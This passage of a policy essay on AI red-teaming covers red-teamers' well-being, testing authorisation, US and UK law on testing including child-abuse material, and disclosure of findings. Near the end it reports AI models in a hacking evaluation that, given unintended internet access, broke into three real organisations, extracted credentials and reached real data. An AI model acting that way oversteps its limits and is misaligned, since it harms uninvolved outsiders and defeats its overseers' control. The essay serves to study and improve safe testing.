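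In interviews afterwards, people described feeling proud and hurt at the same time. "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry," one said. Another felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot had learned from society at large. Some found it comforting when an attack failed, as if the chatbot had taken their side. But a man whose attacks all failed was ashamed of having tried to make it agree that he was inferior. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

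Participants also described benefits. They came to see their experience of discrimination as expertise that outsiders lacked, and hoped their work would protect other people. Some became more sceptical of chatbots. Fourteen thought 45 minutes was too short, and most said they would take part again.

Kim and colleagues call this empowerment. They based the finding on interviews, not on a scale, and the participants had just heard in their introduction that red-teaming makes AI safer. The introduction may have encouraged people to describe the session as a mission, though that doesn't make the feeling insincere. An hour after a session is also too early to know whether the feeling or the distress will last.

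The study had no control group, as the researchers acknowledge, so the distress might have come from writing the prompts, from reading the insults, or from spending 45 minutes thinking about discrimination. A future study could have a second group read the first group's transcripts without writing anything. If the writers felt worse than the readers, that would be direct evidence for the idea behind interactional labour.

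Kim and colleagues also suggest that success at the task may conflict with well-being, but the correlations they report don't show that successful attackers fared worse. People who said they had tried harder tended to lose more self-esteem, and those who were more frustrated had larger increases in negative feelings.

The study left out applicants who seemed most at risk, and staff trained in counselling watched the others for signs of distress, so the session may have been easier on people than ordinary red-teaming. But the participants were attacking a stereotype about themselves, which many red-teamers don't have to do.

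Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 had a better experience. The company measured their well-being in several ways, and Pendse and colleagues report that they generally felt positive about the task. They had chosen their own topics and kept the conversations short. A small minority wrote most of the attacks, and they may have been the people who minded the task least. Liking a task also doesn't rule out distress, since most of Kim's participants wanted to continue with a task that had, on average, upset them.

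### Which protections have any evidence behind them

Some protections limit who does the work and what they have to do. OpenAI's guidance on outside red-teamers recommends informed consent, fair pay and mental health resources. Consent requires an honest description of the job, but one worker told Zhang and colleagues that their own team was recruiting with an "absurdly vague" description. Workers are also hardly free to stop if they lose pay by stopping, which is why Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who left early, and one participant did stop ten minutes before the end.

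Letting people choose or refuse topics is harder on a small team. A worker who belongs to a targeted group may be the best person to test for slurs against it, and may also be harmed the most by doing it every week. A red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a team shouldn't consist entirely of white men, but also that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself could have a lasting effect. Pendse and colleagues suggest varying the projects each person works on, an idea they take from research on social workers.

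Other protections separate the worker from the role. After a performance, some actors "de-role" by marking their return to being themselves and then discussing with others how the part felt. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could use a separate computer profile and alias for attacks, and think of the malicious user as someone they work alongside instead of someone they become. These methods are appealing because they address the strain of playing a malicious user, which moderators don't have to do, but Pendse and colleagues propose them without reporting a trial.

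Kim and colleagues also propose rewarding testers for finding good answers, which would give developers examples to train on. In their study, only a discriminatory answer counted as success, so participants had to hope for insulting answers.

Two surveys indirectly support limits on working time. Spence linked exposure to distress, and Zhang linked long stretches of work to poor sleep. Neither finding shows that a cap would help. Kim and colleagues stopped everyone after 45 minutes, so they could not compare that limit with longer sessions.

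Researchers have tested a few protections for moderators, with mostly discouraging results. Facebook and other companies let moderators blur images or turn them grey. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach, which seems not to have reduced the harm. Cook and colleagues showed experienced moderators pleasant pictures, such as baby animals, during breaks in a simulated task, and the moderators became more stressed. Red-teamers who work with text can't use blurring, because they have to read the sentences they judge.

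In one three-month trial of resilience training for moderators, burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed about the same. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* follows moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months. Kim and colleagues want this kind of follow-up for red-teamers.

Talking to colleagues looks more promising. Pendse and colleagues report that in another survey by Spence and colleagues, *Content Moderator Coping Strategies*, moderators who did so were less distressed. Distress was also lower where mental health services were available, but not among the people who used them. People usually look for help when they already feel bad, so the services may still have been useful. Some moderators avoid counsellors because they fear that describing what they have seen would upset the counsellor, or that the counsellor might report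 to their employer. Pendse and colleagues therefore suggest paying current and former content moderators to act as peer supporters for red-teamers.

Kim and colleagues used several protections at once, including consent, monitoring, a breathing exercise and a debriefing, but did not compare their effects. The breathing exercise and debriefing came after the second set of questionnaires, so the scores can't reflect any effect they had.

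### Contractors, secrecy and automation

Many of these protections depend on an employer to provide them. Pendse and colleagues describe a contract moderator at Facebook who had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist. Everyone in Zhang's survey reported having access to professional support, but more than three quarters were full-time employees. In the interviews, one worker said well-being sessions "are not for vendors", meaning staff from outside firms.

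Confidentiality agreements can make it harder to use the support that seems to help most. In Gauthier's international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had worse symptoms of depression. Among moderators with a qualifying trauma, those who had told fewer people also had worse symptoms of PTSD. The smaller American sample didn't show this, and the cause could run the other way, since unhappy people may talk less. Still, the international finding is a good reason not to make workers keep more secret than security requires.

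Pendse and colleagues think these agreements cover the weaknesses a red-teamer finds but may not cover how the work made her feel. If so, red-teamers from different companies could support one another. A professional body, like the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, could also bargain for paid time to de-role and for health insurance. But workers who rely on this uncertain reading could risk their contracts. Employers could remove the doubt by stating in writing that workers can discuss their own health.

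Secrecy also makes public pressure less likely. Pendse and colleagues write that the 1911 Triangle Shirtwaist Factory fire in New York, which killed 146 people, helped bring about safety laws because the deaths were so public. They doubt that anything similar will happen for red-teamers, whose injuries are private and whose successes are hard to see. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues, "You only notice [red teaming work] when something goes wrong."

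Automation is the most direct protection, because a model can write as a trafficker thousands of times without psychological harm. In 2023, some content workers told Zhang's team that they welcomed tools that reduced what they had to see, and that they didn't expect to lose their jobs to these tools. But developers relied less on attacker models then.

Gillespie and colleagues worry about how companies will respond to automation, which may hide the people who remain and take money away from their care. Pendse and colleagues add that models may handle the familiar attacks and leave people with whatever the models' training data covers badly, which could be stranger and more disturbing. Total exposure might then fall while the job got worse for those still doing it. Readers could not detect this from the number of automated attacks alone. A report would also need to give the hours people spent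 writing prompts and reading answers, what kind of material they saw, and whether they were employees or contractors.

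## Permission, law and harm to outsiders

A red-teamer's employer gives her permission to attack its product. She needs that permission more than a moderator needs anything similar, because she causes the forbidden output, usually by doing something the company forbids its customers to do. The company's logs alone might not be enough to distinguish her from a real attacker.

### What permission has to cover

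A proper authorisation specifies who is granting it, which system the testers may attack, what methods they may use and for how long. A request such as "Please test our app" leaves almost all of this unspecified. Suppose a hospital is about to buy a meal planner, and the planner's maker hires two outside testers. Their letter of authorisation might contain these terms.

| | What the letter allows | What it leaves out |
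|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The company that makes the planner | The language model's developer and the hospital, which haven't signed |
| System | A test copy filled with invented patients | The live app |
| Methods | Prompts, uploaded documents and web pages the testers control | Tricking staff into giving up passwords |
| Period | 1 to 19 March | Another attempt in April |
| Findings | An encrypted folder and a report to the maker | Posting transcripts before the repair |

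The easiest mistake is to get permission from only one of the companies involved. The maker can let people attack its app, but it rents the language model from a developer with separate terms of use. If that developer sees a stream of requests for dangerous diets, it may close the maker's account, even if the testers have a letter of permission from the maker.

Employees on an internal red team usually need less paperwork because attacking the product is their job. A written scope still protects them by stating what they may test. Being on the team would do little to justify moving from the test copy into real patients' records.

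A bug bounty gives the same kind of permission as a letter of permission, but to anyone who follows its published rules, so those rules matter as much as the letter would. For example, a programme that covers only data theft offers little protection to someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse advice to patients with foreign names.

### Testing without it

That researcher might work at a university and have no arrangement with the developer. She needs hundreds of conversations, many of which will look like misuse. The most likely consequence is that the developer suspends her account, which could end the study without any legal action. The developer could also claim that she broke its terms of use.

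Computer misuse law is a more serious worry. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access computers without authorisation. A researcher could argue that she had an account and that the chatbot answered her questions, but the law on this point is unsettled, and she may not want to risk a court case.

Copyright law is relevant because companies protect their software with digital locks. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally makes it unlawful to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years.

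In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that this would have included studies of biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), a group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, supported the request, citing a letter with many signatories as evidence that legal uncertainty was likely to deter such research. The signatures show that many people were worried, but not how many studies they abandoned.

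Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, recommended against the exemption. She sent her recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), to the Librarian of Congress on 18 October 2024, and the final rule followed later that month. According to Law360, she accepted that trustworthy AI was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official, Suzy Wilson, as saying that the decision was not a statement about the policy behind the research.

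Perlmutter's reasoning is hard to fault on this point. A copyright exemption would not have reopened anyone's account.

The researchers' request did lead the Copyright Office to clarify that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201, as Alger (2024) reports in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cautions in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that this clarification isn't an exemption. It warns that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may still apply, and that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for independent AI research unless the purpose is security.

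Purpose could therefore decide whether the work is legal. Two researchers might break the same encryption, one to see if customer data could leak and the other to look for racial bias. The first might qualify for an existing exemption for security research, while the second would have no such exemption to rely on if someone objected. The dispute over whether testing for bias counts as security work could thus affect a researcher's legal position.

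### Promises not to punish researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided the researcher follows established practices for disclosing security weaknesses. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect the same research from account termination. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue could still stop their work by closing their accounts.

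Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition is that companies shouldn't have sole discretion to decide whether research was done in good faith. They say Meta and Anthropic both reserved that discretion at the time. A company embarrassed by a finding could therefore decide whether the person who found it deserved protection.

Companies reasonably object that anyone caught misusing a chatbot could claim to be a researcher. Conduct would help to identify genuine researchers, who can register their plans beforehand, stop once they have shown the flaw, leave other people's data alone and report what they found. An independent body such as a university could also vouch for them, though that would favour people who already belong to one.

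A company's promise covers only what that company controls. Authorising the research weakens any claim that the researcher had no right to access its systems, but the company can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose software she reaches during the work.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and a way to pass reports on to everyone who may be affected. A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on others, so a researcher who tells only the developer whose model she tested could leave the others exposed.

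These proposals mostly depend on companies agreeing to them. For one kind of material, agreement from the company isn't enough.

### Child sexual abuse material

A company cannot give its testers permission to commit a crime. If a model might produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the developer has a strong reason to find out before offenders do, but a tester who checks may have to create an image that is illegal to make or possess.

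Moderators deal with this material under established rules. In the United States, online services must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it. Many also use hash matching, which compares an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. This can remove a known image without anyone looking at it, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*.

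An image that a model has just generated won't be in the database of known images. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also wants certain services to use automated tools that detect previously unknown material. Its measures, expected from early 2027 if Parliament approves them, would require platforms to ban users who generate CSAM, and an unannounced tester would look like one of those users.

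#### The law in the United Kingdom

A realistic image of child sexual abuse can be illegal in the UK even if no real child was involved. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that in 1994 Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A 2009 law covers some other images, such as cartoons. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted in the article, thinks it may be unclear which offence applies to a picture that is highly realistic but still recognisably artificial, though that uncertainty is of little help to a tester.

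The 1978 law has a few exceptions. One, *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, lets a defendant avoid conviction by proving that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer who argued that safety testing prevents crime would have to prove this in court after making the image. The UK government evidently didn't think companies should rely on this exception. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as legally blocked from testing for this material, or at significant legal risk if they try, and adds that developers therefore can't check whether their safeguards work.

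The government announced a remedy on 12 November 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the law would let ministers authorise testers, including AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and helps remove CSAM online. The Foundation had recorded 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 199 in 2024.

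Those amendments are part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The relevant power came into force on 29 June, but it doesn't protect testers by itself. Ministers have to make regulations that provide the defence, both Houses of Parliament have to approve them, and the Secretary of State has to authorise the particular tester. A developer that started testing because of the announcement could still be committing an offence.

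The power covers more than images of children. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) says that the change would allow tests for advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. The listed offences include requesting a fake intimate image of an adult as well as creating one, apparently because lawmakers thought a tester might need protection for the request, whatever the system produced. The list covers only sexual and obscene material, so it wouldn't protect someone whose tests produced a terrorist manual.

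Authorisation can come with conditions and fees, and the Secretary of State may suspend or withdraw it. The memorandum also raises the possibility that an authorised tester will seriously breach the safety conditions, and regulations under the Act can make this a crime punishable by a fine. Speaking for the government in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Lord Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards".

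This is much closer to a licence than to the safe harbour that Longpre's group wants. The state decides beforehand who may test, which is reasonable when an impostor could use the defence to collect abuse images. But the arrangement gives ministers the kind of discretion that the researchers didn't want companies to have. Parliament will debate the regulations but doesn't have to approve individual authorisations. A small charity or university group may find the fees and safeguards harder to manage than a large developer would.

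The power permits testing but doesn't require it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory. Her point is good, because a careless developer can decline to apply. ITPro's *Reports* describes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as willing to consider requiring AI testing more generally before deployment if it proved necessary.

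The Act treats moderators differently from testers. It makes it an offence to run, maintain or moderate an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that someone without that intention won't be guilty, which protects ordinary moderators. A tester needs authorisation under the new scheme, even if her intentions are equally good.

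Developers may also be at legal risk from other people's use of a model. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) opens with the imagined arrest of a company's chief executive, a researcher who published a model and the founder of a start-up, all accused of facilitating CSAM. It argues that providers can take steps to reduce this risk. But the British factsheet says the Act's new offence on image generators is aimed at offenders who optimise models to make CSAM and won't criminalise AI developers. If the paper is right about the wider risk, though, a developer could have legal reasons both to test its model and to fear testing it.

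Automating the test may not remove the legal risk. A script can spare employees from writing the prompts and perhaps from seeing the results, but the company may still have made and stored an illegal image.

#### The law in the United States

American law is less settled because the Constitution protects some images that would be illegal in Britain. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show children, where the material wasn't obscene and no real child was involved. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) examines how such limits affect prosecutions over AI-generated material.

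They are a poor basis for a testing programme because testers can't be sure beforehand that an image won't be obscene or resemble a real child. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, many generated abuse images also come from open-source models whose training data included pictures of real victims. Removing those pictures is valuable and doesn't require anyone to generate more abuse images, but it can't show whether the finished model is safe.

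Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create a safe harbour for companies that test their models for CSAM. She repeated the call in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that current laws don't adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users. She thinks this makes companies afraid to test.

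Her precedent comes from computer security. According to Newser's summary of the article, the Justice Department began to protect good-faith security researchers in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries. It did so through a policy on whom federal prosecutors should charge. The policy didn't change the law or stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. A statute would give testers firmer protection.

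A statute would still have to define who counts as a tester, set rules for storing or destroying the images, and specify who checks compliance. Without these rules, an offender caught with abuse images could say he was doing research. Pfefferkorn's proposal is for responsible testing, so she isn't asking Congress to accept that excuse. But a broad exemption that let each company decide what "responsible" means would be much harder to defend than the British licence.

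### People who never agreed to the test

A developer can authorise attacks on its own model but not on other people's computers. This wasn't much of a problem when the worst result of a test was offensive text on a tester's screen.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told its models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials, including passwords, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

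The "controlled environment" in President Biden's 2023 definition therefore has to limit what a system can do, as well as who sees its answers. If a model can act, somebody must test every route to the internet before the exercise starts, because telling the model in the prompt that it has no internet access doesn't block anything. The instructions should name the permitted targets, and someone should watch the exercise as it happens and be able to stop it. The organisers also need a plan for telling outsiders who may have been harmed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached when it published its account hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves.

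The outside company that ran the test environment had permission to attack an invented business. That permission did not cover the real organisations in these incidents, which had no part in the exercise. Content moderation can also harm outsiders, for instance when a platform wrongly bans a small shop that depends on it, but the shop's owner at least had an account there and can appeal.

The UK's data protection regulator told Reuters that it was monitoring the recent hacking incidents, according to ITPro. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan announced changes to a cybersecurity bill in October 2026, including provisions on identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. The details were not yet settled. Such a rule should cover near misses because a model that finds an open route to the internet and happens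 not to use it has exposed the same fault in the test as one that does.

### What to do with the findings

Red-teamers accumulate dangerous material, which may include working jailbreaks, hateful text, private data that a model has revealed and perhaps instructions for a weapon. The material that content moderators review can be just as unpleasant, but it doesn't usually include a tested method for producing more of it.

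Only people who need the files should have access to them, and the team should decide in advance when to delete them. Keeping everything for years makes it easier to repeat a test but makes a leak more damaging. With CSAM, following the usual advice to save the evidence can create a legal problem, which is one reason the authorisation needs to include rules on storage.

The details that let a developer reproduce and fix a failure would be just as useful to an attacker. The researcher can give the full details privately to the developer, who can use them to check whether a fix works.

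Outsiders often give a developer a deadline to fix a flaw before they publish it. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT waited 90 days. A deadline can put pressure on a company that would rather do nothing, but it works less well for a model that people can download, because the developer can't repair every copy already downloaded.

Researchers can often describe the kind of attack, how reliably it works and what harm it could cause without publishing its wording. Anthropic took a similar approach with its 2026 incidents. It planned to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations affected. It was also discussing a review in which METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, would have access to all the transcripts. This would let METR check Anthropic's account without exposing three companies' weaknesses to the public.

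The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, from an industry body, points out that more harmful outputs may mean that a company has tested more or become better at detecting them. If one developer reports 40 failures in 100,000 attempts and another reports two in 50, the first looks worse on totals alone, although its failure rate is one-hundredth of the second's. Publishing only totals would give companies a reason to test less. The Tech Coalition's members have an obvious interest in this argument, but it is correct, and the remedy is to publish more about the testing.

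A company can keep a working attack secret and still say who did the testing, what they looked for and whether anyone fixed what they found. If it withholds those facts too, outsiders can't tell a careful exercise from a careless one, and rival developers may spend months rediscovering the same flaw. Confidentiality agreements make this worse if they stop testers from correcting a misleading public claim.

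Full publication also has a drawback, because a jailbreak printed in a paper is available to people who could never have invented it, and the researcher can't take it back. But secrecy protects users only while attackers don't find the weakness themselves, and a company can't be certain that they haven't. Giving the details to independent reviewers and setting a date for a public summary avoids the worst of both problems, as long as the company can't choose only friendly reviewers.

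People who doubt the results of CSAM testing can't ask to see the evidence. British ministers could require testers, as a condition of authorisation, to publish how many attempts they made, how often the safeguards failed and whether the developer repaired them, without releasing any prompts or images.
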